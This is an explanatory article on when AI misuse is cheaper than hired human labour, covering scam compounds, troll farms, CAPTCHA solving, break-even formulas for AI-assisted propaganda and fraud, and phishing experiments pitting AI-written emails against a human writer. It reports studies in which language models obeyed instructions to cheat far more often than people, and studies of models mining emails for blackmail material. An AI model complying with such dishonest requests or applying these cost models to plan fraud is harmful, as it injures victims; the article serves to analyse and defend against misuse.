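# When AI Misuse Is Cheaper Than Hiring Humans to Do the Same Harm

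## How labour costs have limited fraud, propaganda and hacking

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to do harm, such as defrauding someone, spreading propaganda under a false name or breaking into a computer. People did these things long before AI could help them, and on any large scale they did so by hiring or coercing others. The cost of that labour limited how much harm they could do and influenced which victims they chose. Software that can write, hold a conversation and find programming errors now offers a substitute. Whether an attacker saves money by switching depends on the cost and quality of the human labour, which both vary greatly between kinds of harm.

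### Three trades that run on human labour

A scam compound is a guarded site, usually in Southeast Asia, where workers run online fraud. Traffickers lure many of these workers with offers of ordinary jobs, and the operators then hold them there by debt, confiscated passports or violence. Workers spend much of their time posing as friends, lovers or investment advisers, messaging victims for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. One person can keep up only so many of these conversations, so an operator who wants more victims needs more workers, and must also house and guard them.

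Troll farms pay people to post propaganda under false identities. The best known, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, had about 600 employees in 2014 and paid them a few dollars an hour, according to press reports collected in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023). Workers have shifts and quotas. A Russian reporter who got through a job interview at a later operation, Cyber Front Z, learned that it expected 200 comments per shift.

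Hacking depends on people with scarcer skills. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider can abuse, and an exploit is working code that abuses it. Specialists who find vulnerabilities can report them to the software's maker, sometimes for a reward, or sell them to brokers, governments or criminals. Buyers pay most for a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix when attackers first use it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a 2017 finding that specialists needed about three weeks on average to turn a vulnerability into an exploit. They conclude that attackers have long had too few trained people to attack all the vulnerable systems available to them.

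### Scalable and non-scalable attacks

Close to two billion people used the internet in 2010, many without even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research (2010), offered an economic explanation. It divided attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as spam, reaching twice as many targets costs much less than twice as much, so C(2N) < 2C(N), where C is the total cost and N is the number of people attacked. A non-scalable attack needs human effort for every target, so C(2N) = 2C(N). The reward in both cases is N × Y × V, where Y is the share of targets who succumb and V is the average sum taken from each victim.

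Some frauds are scalable only at first. Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, gives the example of the "Nigerian prince" email, which is sent in bulk but requires the fraudster to individually persuade everyone who replies. The paper also classes spear phishing, in which a deceptive message is written for one recipient, as non-scalable, because somebody has to research the recipient first.

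Herley illustrated the effect of labour costs with a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each target, at the US minimum wage of $7.25, can reach 386 people. To break even, that attacker has to take an average of $7.25 per target, counting those who never fall for it, while the spammer needs less than a thousandth of a cent.

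Targeted attackers can partly make up for their smaller reach with a higher success rate. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails fooled 16 per cent of recipients and personalised ones 72 per cent. That 4.5-fold improvement does little to offset reaching a hundred thousand times fewer people. A targeted attacker could still match spam in some cases, because spam's success rate is so low. Herley gives a yield of 8 in 100 million for pharmaceutical spam, or about 28 sales from 350 million emails, which an attacker targeting 386 people would match by making 28 sales. But mass attackers also flood the market with whatever they steal and push its price down, while an hour of the targeted attacker's labour costs the same as before.

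A targeted attacker does better to look for people worth far more than average. This works only if wealth is concentrated and visible to outsiders. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 per cent, but the argument holds for a considerably larger share if the distribution is still highly uneven. Attacking anyone else individually was a waste of the attacker's time. Herley told the workshop where the paper was presented that "most users never see most attacks," as reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

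Finding the people worth attacking is also expensive. In the later paper, Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Few signs are that good, and an attacker who relies on a weaker one spends the profits on people who yield nothing.

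Murphy and Stone describe a large class of companies that run old software and install security fixes late. A UK government survey they cite found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks. Most of these companies escaped attack, again because skilled attackers had better uses for their time. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) explains that obscure software was protected in a similar way. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not close to a thousand times less, so attackers targeted the popular program.

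Skilled labour was never the only limit. Murphy and Stone also credit the fear of arrest and the availability of well-paid legal jobs in software. Attacks also need things besides labour, such as accounts, phone numbers and a way to launder money. Herley gives the example of bank passwords, which thieves can steal by the million. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule" who will accept the transfer and send the money on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule is good for only one or two transfers, so cheaper passwords don't help a thief who has run out of mules.

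### What a language model changes

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and produce computer code on request. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, and allowed to take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A hosted model runs on the computers of its provider, who charges for its use, can monitor that use and can close accounts. An open-weight model can be downloaded by anyone and run privately, where the provider cannot see how it is used.

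Carlini and colleagues describe the consequence for crime much as Herley does. Attackers have had to choose between a crude attack on millions of people and a careful attack on one. Language models may allow careful attacks on millions, because a small computing charge can replace an hour of a person's close attention. To test this, they ran models over the Enron archive, half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the collapsed energy company, looking for material that a thief or blackmailer could use. The cheapest hosted models of early 2025 searched the archive for $60 to $100, well under a dollar per employee. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 for the whole archive but found only about half as many passwords, and such tools cannot detect an extramarital affair, which the language model did. An attacker facing Herley's selection problem can now afford to examine everyone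 before deciding whom to pursue.

Mistakes matter less in these attacks than in most uses of AI. Carlini and colleagues note that if a tenth of attempts fail because the model reports a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the revenue.

An AI-written personal message is still non-scalable by Herley's formula, since the thousandth costs as much to generate as the first, but that cost is now much smaller. On Herley's figures, personalising spam would pay only if it added less than $0.00002 per email. In 2023, Musser estimated that a post of some 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, cost $0.0024, over a hundred times that limit. By 2025, according to Carlini and colleagues, a model that beat the original GPT-4 on their task cost a hundredth as much. At that price, a short message costs about as much as Herley's limit allows,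 and personalisation would pay for any fraud that earns more per message than pill spam. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) notes in passing that Herley's finding that personalised mass attacks do not pay may no longer hold.

### CAPTCHAs: from hired solvers to machines

The small illicit market for solving CAPTCHAs has already gone through this change, and researchers recorded its prices as it happened. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, originally a line of distorted letters, that a website uses to check that a visitor is human. It is meant to stop programs from, for example, opening thousands of email accounts.

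Attackers got round CAPTCHAs by paying people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, bought from eight such services and traced the wages behind them. In 2007 solvers could earn as much as $10 per thousand puzzles. As recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam, the typical offer fell to $1.50 by mid-2008 and $0.75 by 2010, when some workers earned $0.50. Customers paid $1 or more per thousand. Most of the services got 86 to 89 per cent of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

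Software could also solve the puzzles, but it could not compete with cheap human labour. Motoyama and colleagues illustrated why with a hypothetical program that costs $10,000 to write and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If human solvers charge $0.50 per thousand answers, the program has to produce 20 million correct answers, from over 65 million attempts, to recover its cost. The website's operators would notice and change the puzzle long before then, and the investment would be lost. The owner of one solving service had tried automation and called it "a big waste of time."

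Modern AI removed the need to write a new program for each type of CAPTCHA, but at first it cost more than human solvers. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a general solver on a hosted model. It solved 60.7 per cent of puzzles across 26 types at 2.4 cents per attempt, or about 4 cents per success. They also field-tested it by signing it up as a worker at a human solving service. An undated price list for human solvers in F5's *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver* gives $0.75 per thousand traditional puzzles and $2.99 per thousand Google reCAPTCHA puzzles, the latter about a third of a cent each.

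Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, tested seven models on 18 puzzle types and found that simple recognition puzzles cost under 10 cents per success. They call this human-like, but their benchmark for human solvers is 0.5 to 2 cents, which is itself several times what the cheapest services charge. The models of late 2025 usually failed puzzles that required counting dice or clicking on a precise spot, and the cost per success was 10 to 100 times higher.

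AI can now solve CAPTCHAs for almost nothing or for far more than human workers charge, depending on the model the attacker uses. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop and got through 463 of 500 reCAPTCHA sessions (92.6 per cent) on a mixture of demonstration pages and live login pages. The median successful session took 57 seconds, slower than a hired human, but the only running cost was a little electricity. These models can look for whatever object the puzzle names, so an attacker no longer has to retrain a model when a website swaps buses for bicycles. A hosted AI assistant they also tested averaged 15 cents on one kind of puzzle and 27 cents on the other, about 50 to 90 times F5's price for human solvers.

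### An early disagreement about propaganda

Well before anyone had good figures, experts disagreed about whether AI or human labour was the more cost-effective way to produce propaganda. Musser quotes the report of a 2020 workshop on models like GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Participants accepted that such a model could produce false or misleading essays, tweets and news stories. Some thought human labour might still be more cost-effective. Others thought automation would be far more cost-effective after counting the expense of training and paying people.

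The sceptics had reasonable grounds, since a person might still have to check everything the model wrote, and human-written disinformation was already very cheap. Writing the posts may also cost little compared with maintaining the network of fake accounts that publishes them. The workshop agreed that someone should study the costs empirically. Three years later, Musser knew of only one public attempt to model them, and it dealt mainly with faked images and audio.

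## How to calculate whether AI is cheaper than hired people

The figure to compare is the cost per success, which is everything an attacker spends on a campaign divided by the number of times it achieves the chosen harm. Propagandists want to change what people believe or do, and fraudsters want money. A price per post would therefore not have settled the disagreement among experts at the 2020 workshop about the cost of propaganda. An analyst can estimate the cost per success in five steps.

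1. Choose the harm to count, and keep it as close as possible to what the attacker wants. In fraud, that is a payment the fraudster gets to keep. Messages and clicks don't count.
2. List everything the attack needs, including non-labour inputs such as accounts, delivery and the victim's attention.
3. Price the whole list twice, once with hired people doing the work and once with AI doing as much of it as it can.
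4. Divide each total by the number of successes that route would bring, which may differ between the two.
5. Find the assumption that is least certain and matters most, and work out how wrong it would have to be to reverse the answer.

The prices in the third step depend on who the attacker is. Musser models a propaganda outlet that already has staff and a network of accounts. A newcomer has neither, so it must include the upfront cost of recruiting people. AI can therefore be cheaper for a newcomer even when an established outlet would spend less by keeping its writers.

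It also helps to price each task separately. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a lawful organisation that assigns work to whichever person or AI system costs least after allowing for risk. In the model, the cheapest candidate does the whole task unless a rule requires a mixture. People and AI work side by side mainly because the cheapest candidate varies by task. A fraud ring might use AI to write to victims and still need people to collect the money.

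### When a human-machine team breaks even

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser argues that most propagandists in 2023 could not have let a language model post unsupervised. The paper therefore compares human writers with a human-machine team, in which the model drafts each post and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects it.

Let w be the hourly wage and L the number of outputs a person can write in an hour, so that each output costs w/L. A reviewer who works a times faster than a writer gets through aL drafts an hour, at a cost of w/(aL) per draft. Generating the draft costs a further c. Only a share p of the drafts is good enough to use (the usable-output rate), so the team needs 1/p drafts for every output it uses. Each usable output then costs

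(w/(aL) + c) / p

and the team is cheaper whenever this comes to less than w/L. Dividing both sides by w/L and rearranging gives

p > 1/a + c/(w/L)

The first term on the right is the time to review a draft divided by the time to write one. The second is the machine's cost divided by the human cost. If the machine costs almost nothing, the condition is roughly a × p > 1. For example, if a reviewer is five times as fast as a writer, AI is cheaper when the reviewer reads fewer than five drafts for each usable one.

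Suppose a worker earns $5 an hour and writes 10 messages an hour, so each message costs $0.50. A reviewer on the same wage can check drafts five times as fast as the worker writes messages, and each draft costs $0.01 to generate with a model. A reviewed draft then costs $0.10 + $0.01 = $0.11, and the team breaks even when the share of drafts that are usable is 0.11/0.50 = 0.22. The model therefore saves money even if the reviewer rejects three drafts out of four. If the usable share is 0.75, a usable message costs about $0.15, or 71 per cent less than a human-written one. If someone reviews every draft, the cost per usable message cannot fall below $0.11, even when every draft is usable.

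Musser points out a trade-off between review speed and the usable-output rate. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects drafts is fast but discards many that a little editing would have saved. In the example, usable messages cost $0.22 each with a reviewer at a = 5 and p = 0.5, and just under $0.20 with a more careful one at a = 3 and p = 0.9. An analyst who takes the speed from one study and the usable-output rate from another may combine values that no single reviewer could achieve.

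Musser had no measurements of propagandists at work and used studies of programmers instead. In one, programmers accepted a quarter of the AI's suggestions and saved about 6 per cent of their time, which implies a value for a of 4.26. Multiplying that by the acceptance rate of 0.25 gives 1.06, so those programmers were barely past the break-even point. Musser let a vary between 2 and 10.

The shortcut a × p > 1 fails where human labour is extremely cheap. The CAPTCHA solver that Teoh and colleagues built cost 2.4 cents per attempt, when customers could hire people for about 0.1 cents per answer. The second term of the condition is then 24. Since p cannot exceed 1, the solver could only have become competitive through a lower cost per attempt, however accurate it was.

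The attacker may also have to pay a fixed cost to set up the model. Dividing that cost by the saving per output gives the number of outputs needed to recover it. Musser cites researchers who spent under $600 on further training to bring an open-weight model to about the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. In the worked example, the team saves $0.35 per message, so it would recover $600 after about 1,700 messages. One Cyber Front Z employee working at the quota would have needed eight or nine shifts to write that many.

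The same arithmetic works for products other than text. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) calculate the cost of a validated vulnerability, meaning one confirmed as real. They add the cost of generating candidate reports to the cost of checking them, then divide by the number that are real. Suppose a candidate costs $2 to generate, a specialist on $100 an hour takes half an hour to check it, and one in ten is real. A validated vulnerability then costs $520, of which the AI accounts for only $20. Pesoli and colleagues insist that checking is part of producing the finding, not a later step. An attacker who needs flaws that are exploitable as well as real would pay for more work and end up with fewer usable flaws, so each one would cost more.

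### From messages to payments

The $0.15 and $0.50 in the example are the costs of writing one message. To calculate the cost per success, suppose that each message also uses $0.40 worth of accounts, phone numbers and delivery, and that one message in 1,000 leads to a payment. The fraudster then spends $900 per payment received with the human writers and $547 with the human-machine team. The team cuts the cost of writing by 71 per cent but the cost per success by only 39 per cent, so comparing writing costs alone would make AI's advantage look almost twice as large as it is.

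Non-labour inputs also make quality more important. If writing were the only cost, the team's messages would need to work only 29 per cent as often as human ones for the fraudster to break even by switching. With the other inputs included, they have to work 61 per cent as often, because each failed message wastes $0.40 of those inputs as well as the cost of the draft.

Analysts can make a similar error with laboratory results. Phishing experiments usually count clicks, since researchers cannot rob their participants, but a click is several steps away from a theft. Suppose a criminal spends $500 to send 10,000 messages. Filters let through 60 per cent, a tenth of the people who receive them click, 30 per cent of those who click enter a password, and the criminal takes money from a fifth of those accounts. The 600 clicks cost $0.83 each, and the 36 thefts cost $13.89 each.

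If AI doubles the number of clicks, the number of thefts will double only if the same share of clicks still leads to a theft. That share may change, because people who click on a more persuasive message may be more or less wary when a page asks for their password. A thief who is already short of money mules also can't make use of more passwords.

### What wages leave out

According to press reports that Musser cites, the Internet Research Agency had a budget of about $10 million in 2014 and set aside half of it for cash payments, probably wages. If so, wages made up only half of the budget. Some of the other half would have gone on non-labour inputs, but employers also have to recruit, train and supervise staff and provide office space. Banerjee and colleagues also count mistakes, absences and staff turnover as costs of employing people.

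These extra costs barely change the break-even point, because they raise the cost of reviewers as well as writers. In the worked example, doubling the hourly cost of labour to $10 raises the cost of a human-written message to $1.00 but lowers the break-even usable-output rate only from 0.22 to 0.21. The saving per message roughly doubles, from $0.35 to $0.72 at a usable-output rate of 0.75. An analyst who leaves out overheads will usually identify the cheaper option correctly but underestimate how much it saves.

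Some risks depend on how many people know about the operation. A single job applicant revealed Cyber Front Z's quota. Employees can also sell information, talk to the police or leave to start a rival business. The human-machine team in the example needs only 27 reviewers to match the output of 100 writers. If each employee has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the operation in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one exposure falls from 63 per cent to 24 per cent. Nobody has good figures for what a leak costs a criminal organisation, so the analyst has to try a range of values.

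People may also refuse to take part. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people and language models obey an instruction to cheat. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report the results of ten die rolls, which paid one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Some asked for honest reports and others for a six every time. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to GPT-4. In another experiment, the agents had to declare income, on which they owed a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Full cheating meant declaring no income.

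Human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 95 per cent in the die-roll experiment and 60 per cent in the tax experiment. The difference persisted when the researchers gave each kind of agent instructions meant for the other, so it did not come from the way people address machines. When the researchers tested three more models on the die-roll instructions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 79 per cent. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best of the warnings the researchers tried. An attacker would have no reason to include one, but the provider of a hosted model could add it.

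Delegating to a machine can also make it easier to ask for cheating. When participants reported the die rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number, about 75 per cent were honest. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were. With written instructions, people in the die-roll experiment did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from other people, and the difference in the tax experiment was small. The effect of the dial matters more for people who have not yet committed fraud, because professional fraudsters have little need to ease their conscience.

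If recruitment worked like the experiment, an organiser would have to approach between two and a half and four people, on average, to find one who would obey. Real organisers choose more carefully. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could see how agents had behaved before preferred the dishonest ones, whether human or machine. Trafficked workers have little opportunity to refuse. The experiment also involved only a few cents and no risk of arrest, and the models it tested are now old. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people or current models would go along with a serious crime, but they do justify including a line for refusals in both the human and AI columns.

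A person who refuses to help still knows what the organiser wanted. When a hosted model refuses, its provider may have a record of the request, and Köbis and colleagues note that using machines can leave more evidence than using people. If the organiser runs an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody else learns of the request when it refuses.

### What token prices leave out

Providers of hosted models charge by the token, and comparisons between AI and human labour often start from that price. It is a fair guide to the cost of a short message but can be a very poor one for a long agent task, because nobody knows beforehand how many tokens the agent will use or whether it will finish.

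Agents' Last Exam, a test from Dawn Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 professional tasks. According to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*, GPT-5.5 passed 24 per cent of them at an average of $3.80 per task, and Claude Fable 5 passed 22 per cent at $15.70. Dividing the average cost by the pass rate gives $15.83 per completed task for GPT-5.5 and $71.36 for Claude Fable 5. Newer models have overtaken both, but the same calculation applies to them.

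Those figures leave out the cost of recognising failures. If someone on $20 an hour has to spend 15 minutes checking each result, every attempt costs $5 more, and the cost per completed task rises to about $37 and $94. The figures also apply only if the attacker doesn't mind which tasks succeed. That is a reasonable assumption for a criminal with thousands of interchangeable victims, but not for a spy who needs to get into one particular network, because a model that cannot do a certain job may keep failing however many attempts the spy pays for.

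Agents use far more tokens than conversations do. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), which draws on records from a marketplace for hosted models, found that agents' share of tokens rose from 19 per cent in December to 79 per cent by the following November. It also found that agents may re-read their own work dozens or hundreds of times during one task. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) cites research in which an agent used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat reply, and the same task could take 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of the average cost.

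The software around the model also affects the cost. Nexithon Technologies describes an experiment in which researchers cut the cost per task by 41 per cent by changing the software that coordinated six models, while keeping the models the same. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that two reviewers reached opposite conclusions about which of those two models was cheaper. It attributes the contradiction to differences in the prompts, the amount of reasoning, the reuse of stored text and the coding software. Nexithon Technologies also cites a McKinsey estimate that tokens make up only 20 to 25 per cent of companies' variable cost of running agents. An attacker's proportions could be quite different, but the estimate suggests that the token bill can be well below the total cost.

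Attackers who use hosted models also have to replace accounts that the provider closes. Musser assumed that replacing one takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $2.50 to $10 at $5 an hour. If the provider closes an account after every 1,000 drafts, this adds at most a cent to the cost of each draft. In the worked example, that raises the cost of a usable message from about $0.15 to $0.16. If the provider closed each account after 20 drafts, the added cost per draft would be 50 times as high.

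An open-weight model removes this risk, but the attacker has to buy, rent or steal the hardware to run it. Musser guessed that a large operation could keep its running costs within ten times what the big providers charged. The costs of the two options do not always move together. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and the rental prices of GPUs, the chips that run these models, went in opposite directions in 2026.

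### Whether AI is getting cheaper

The average price of tokens for large models fell by 39 per cent between October and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Total spending still rose by 8 per cent because customers used many more tokens. The average is weighted by usage, so it can fall when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no provider cuts its prices. Phillips cautions in *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) that no single token price captures all activity. Nexithon Technologies reports that the research firm Gartner advised companies in November to compare models by cost per successful task instead.

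*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how the cost of a fixed standard of work changes over time. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a set of tests by the token price at the time. The tests covered science questions, mathematics and software repairs, and the prices ran from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost half. The software results rest on only 21 data points.

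Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because developers built larger models that also did more reasoning. An attacker who needs only last year's capabilities still pays much less for them this year, but one who always needs the best model pays more. IMD, a business school, describes the same pattern for companies, with old capabilities becoming cheap while the price of the newest ones resets with each generation.

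In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord asked whether the best agents were losing their price advantage over people. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord divided the agent's cost for a task of that length by the number of hours a person would need, then compared the resulting hourly rate with $120 for a human software engineer.

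Ord read the costs off a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending. At their most economical, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. But the hourly cost climbed steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On tasks of around an hour and a half, the end of its range, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" of exponentially rising hourly costs, and that agents might be able to do some long tasks well before it was economical to use them.

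Ord acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The chart covers few models, and METR seems to have estimated the prices of the OpenAI ones from an older, more expensive model, which could make them look several times too expensive. Ord's calculation may also overstate costs by dividing the price of a long task by the length of a shorter one, because a larger budget extends a model's time horizon partly by letting it finish tasks much longer than that horizon.

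Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied mainly to another of Ord's essays, but it also objected to this one. It said Ord compared only models that were among the best when they came out, which leaves out how quickly each level of ability gets cheaper afterwards. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Because GPT-5.2 cost more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year, in line with Gundlach and colleagues. It acknowledged that the real decline may be slower, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in practice.

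CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published in August 2026, estimates an even faster decline. Using measured costs per task, it found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before. So even if Ord's argument is right about the newest models, defenders can take little lasting comfort from it. A task too expensive to hand to an agent this year may be affordable next year, unless it keeps getting harder, as breaking into a well-defended system does.

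Whether AI saves money depends on the labour it would replace. If the rates for software work carry over, an agent at $13 an hour is far cheaper than a $120-an-hour engineer but more expensive than a $5-an-hour troll. For short messages, further cuts in the model's price hardly matter. In the worked example, reducing the model's charge from $0.01 to $0.001 per draft lowers the cost of a usable message from 14.7 cents to 13.5 cents, because nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's time. The attacker would save far more by finding a model whose drafts need less review.

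### Testing the weakest assumption

Each input has a break-even value, at which AI and hired people cost the same if the other inputs don't change. The further that value is from the estimate, the less the input matters to which option is cheaper. The following table gives the break-even values for the worked example, with the $0.40 of non-labour inputs per message included.

| Assumption | Estimate | Break-even value |
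|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $5 | $0.18 |
| Model's charge per draft | $0.01 | $0.275 |
| Speed of reviewing relative to writing | 5 times | 1.4 times |
| Usable-output rate | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Success of the team's messages relative to human ones | 100% | 61% |

The wage and the model's price are the easiest figures to look up, but they matter least here. The model could cost 27 times as much before human writers became competitive. The result depends much more on how well the messages work on their targets, which can't be looked up in a price list. The most useful way to improve this estimate is to find experiments that compare AI and human messages on the same kind of victim.

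Testing one input at a time can give false confidence. Suppose reviewers are only three times as fast as writers, half the drafts are usable and the team's messages succeed 80 per cent as often. AI would remain cheaper if only one of these were true. If all three are, it costs $942 per payment, against $900 for human writers. To account for such combinations, Musser gave each uncertain input a range, drew 10,000 random combinations and calculated the break-even point for each. The average break-even point was a usable-output rate of about 25 per cent. The spread is equally informative because it shows how often the answer changes.

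### Prices and profits

The market price of a product can cover more than the human labour needed to make it. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, according to a press report that Pesoli and colleagues cite. A buyer at that price is also paying for scarcity, reliability and the assurance that nobody else has the same thing, so comparing it with an AI bill of a few thousand dollars would overstate the saving. The products also differ if the AI model has only reported a flaw that nobody has yet turned into a working attack.

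The cost of hiring people depends on what the attacker would do without AI. If a government would buy its exploits, the cost is the market price. If it would employ its own specialists, the cost is their salaries and overheads, including for the months in which they find nothing. The CAPTCHA trade had a similar difference on a smaller scale, since customers paid more than solvers earned.

The cheaper option can be less profitable. Suppose human scammers cost $100 per success and take an average of $1,000 from each victim, while AI costs $40 per success but takes only $300, perhaps because it is worse at winning the trust of wealthy people. The profit per victim is $900 with people and $260 with AI. If the fraudster has enough money mules for only 50 victims a month, people are more profitable, making $45,000 a month compared with $13,000 for AI. If there are plenty of mules, and the staff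 can handle only 50 victims a month while AI can handle 500, AI makes $130,000 and becomes the more profitable option because it robs ten times as many people, though each loses less.

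## Phishing emails: AI compared with human writers

Phishing is easier to measure than most crimes because researchers can send people harmless imitations and count the clicks. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, used AI to write personalised emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament for a fraction of a cent each, but sent none of them. Two later research groups sent AI-written emails and got different results on whether they work as well as a skilled person's.

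### A field experiment at a German university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented the larger study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, in August 2026. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig as part of the university's regular security training. A week before the first emails, staff received a message with a warning about the exercise and instructions to delete anything suspicious.

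The researchers first searched the web for each email address. They found public information about 4,010 people and nothing about the other 3,731, so those 3,731 could receive only generic emails. Of the people with public information, 3,310 received a spear-phishing email from AI, 100 received one from a human writer and 600 received a generic email for comparison.

For the AI emails, software read up to five web pages about each person, condensed them into a profile, chose a plausible outside sender and wrote a message. It used small open-weight models on a single GPU. The human writer was a senior researcher with expertise in phishing. They had access to the same information and spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each target. The human-written generic email imitated a password-reset notice, and the AI-written one invited staff to take part in a survey.

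| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Clicks per email sent | Clicks per email delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Human spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| AI generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Human generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The paper gives its headline rates of 10.0, 24.2, 3.7 and 4.1 per cent as shares of delivered emails. The 10.0 per cent is a share of emails sent, but correcting this makes little difference.

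The paper's claim that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate depends on the comparison group. Most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who clicked less often. Among people with public information, the AI-written generic email got 18 clicks from 264 deliveries (6.8 per cent) and the human-written one got 14 from 283 (4.9 per cent). The click rate with AI personalisation was only 1.5 to 2.1 times these rates.

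The evidence that the human writer outperformed AI is stronger, although it rests on only 24 clicks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the human click rate runs from about 17 to 34 per cent, well above AI's 10 per cent. However, a typical criminal might not write as well as a senior phishing researcher.

The AI-written emails were least effective when the models had the most information about the recipient. They got clicks from 12.7 per cent of people with the shortest profiles and 6.3 per cent of those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to repeat concrete details when they had only a few, but to paraphrase more vaguely when they had many.

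The university exempted all the emails from its spam filter, which a real attacker could not count on. The filter might not have stopped many, since it flagged only 1 of 3,949 when the researchers ran their emails through it. But the researchers also note that defenders could easily have used the reused sender names to block the campaign once they noticed it.

### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues report the cost per email but not per click, so the per-click figures here are calculated from their data. The 4,010 AI emails cost about $120 in total, with $20 going to web searches and roughly $100 to 50 hours of GPU time at an assumed $2 an hour. That is $0.03 per email. One email in ten got a click, so each click cost about $0.30.

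The 100 human-written emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes and got 24 clicks, or 29 minutes of work per click. At $10 an hour, each click costs $4.86. AI is cheaper whenever the writer earns more than about $0.62 an hour. Some CAPTCHA solvers in 2010 earned less (about $0.13 an hour at the lowest piece rate), but they almost certainly could not have done a senior researcher's job.

This result holds even if the data contain large errors. If the true human click rate were at the top of its confidence interval, the break-even wage would be $0.86. If spam filters stopped half of the AI emails and none of the human ones, the break-even wage would be $1.23.

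Expensive non-labour inputs could make human writers cheaper than AI. In the other main study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues estimate that the internet domains needed for sending cost about $0.01 per email. Adding that to the cost of both AI and human emails raises the break-even wage to only $0.74 an hour. But if each email needed $0.40 worth of accounts, phone numbers and delivery, as in the earlier worked example, the break-even wage would be $5.44. A good writer on $5 an hour would then be cheaper per click than AI, because the writer would waste fewer of those inputs on people who don't click.

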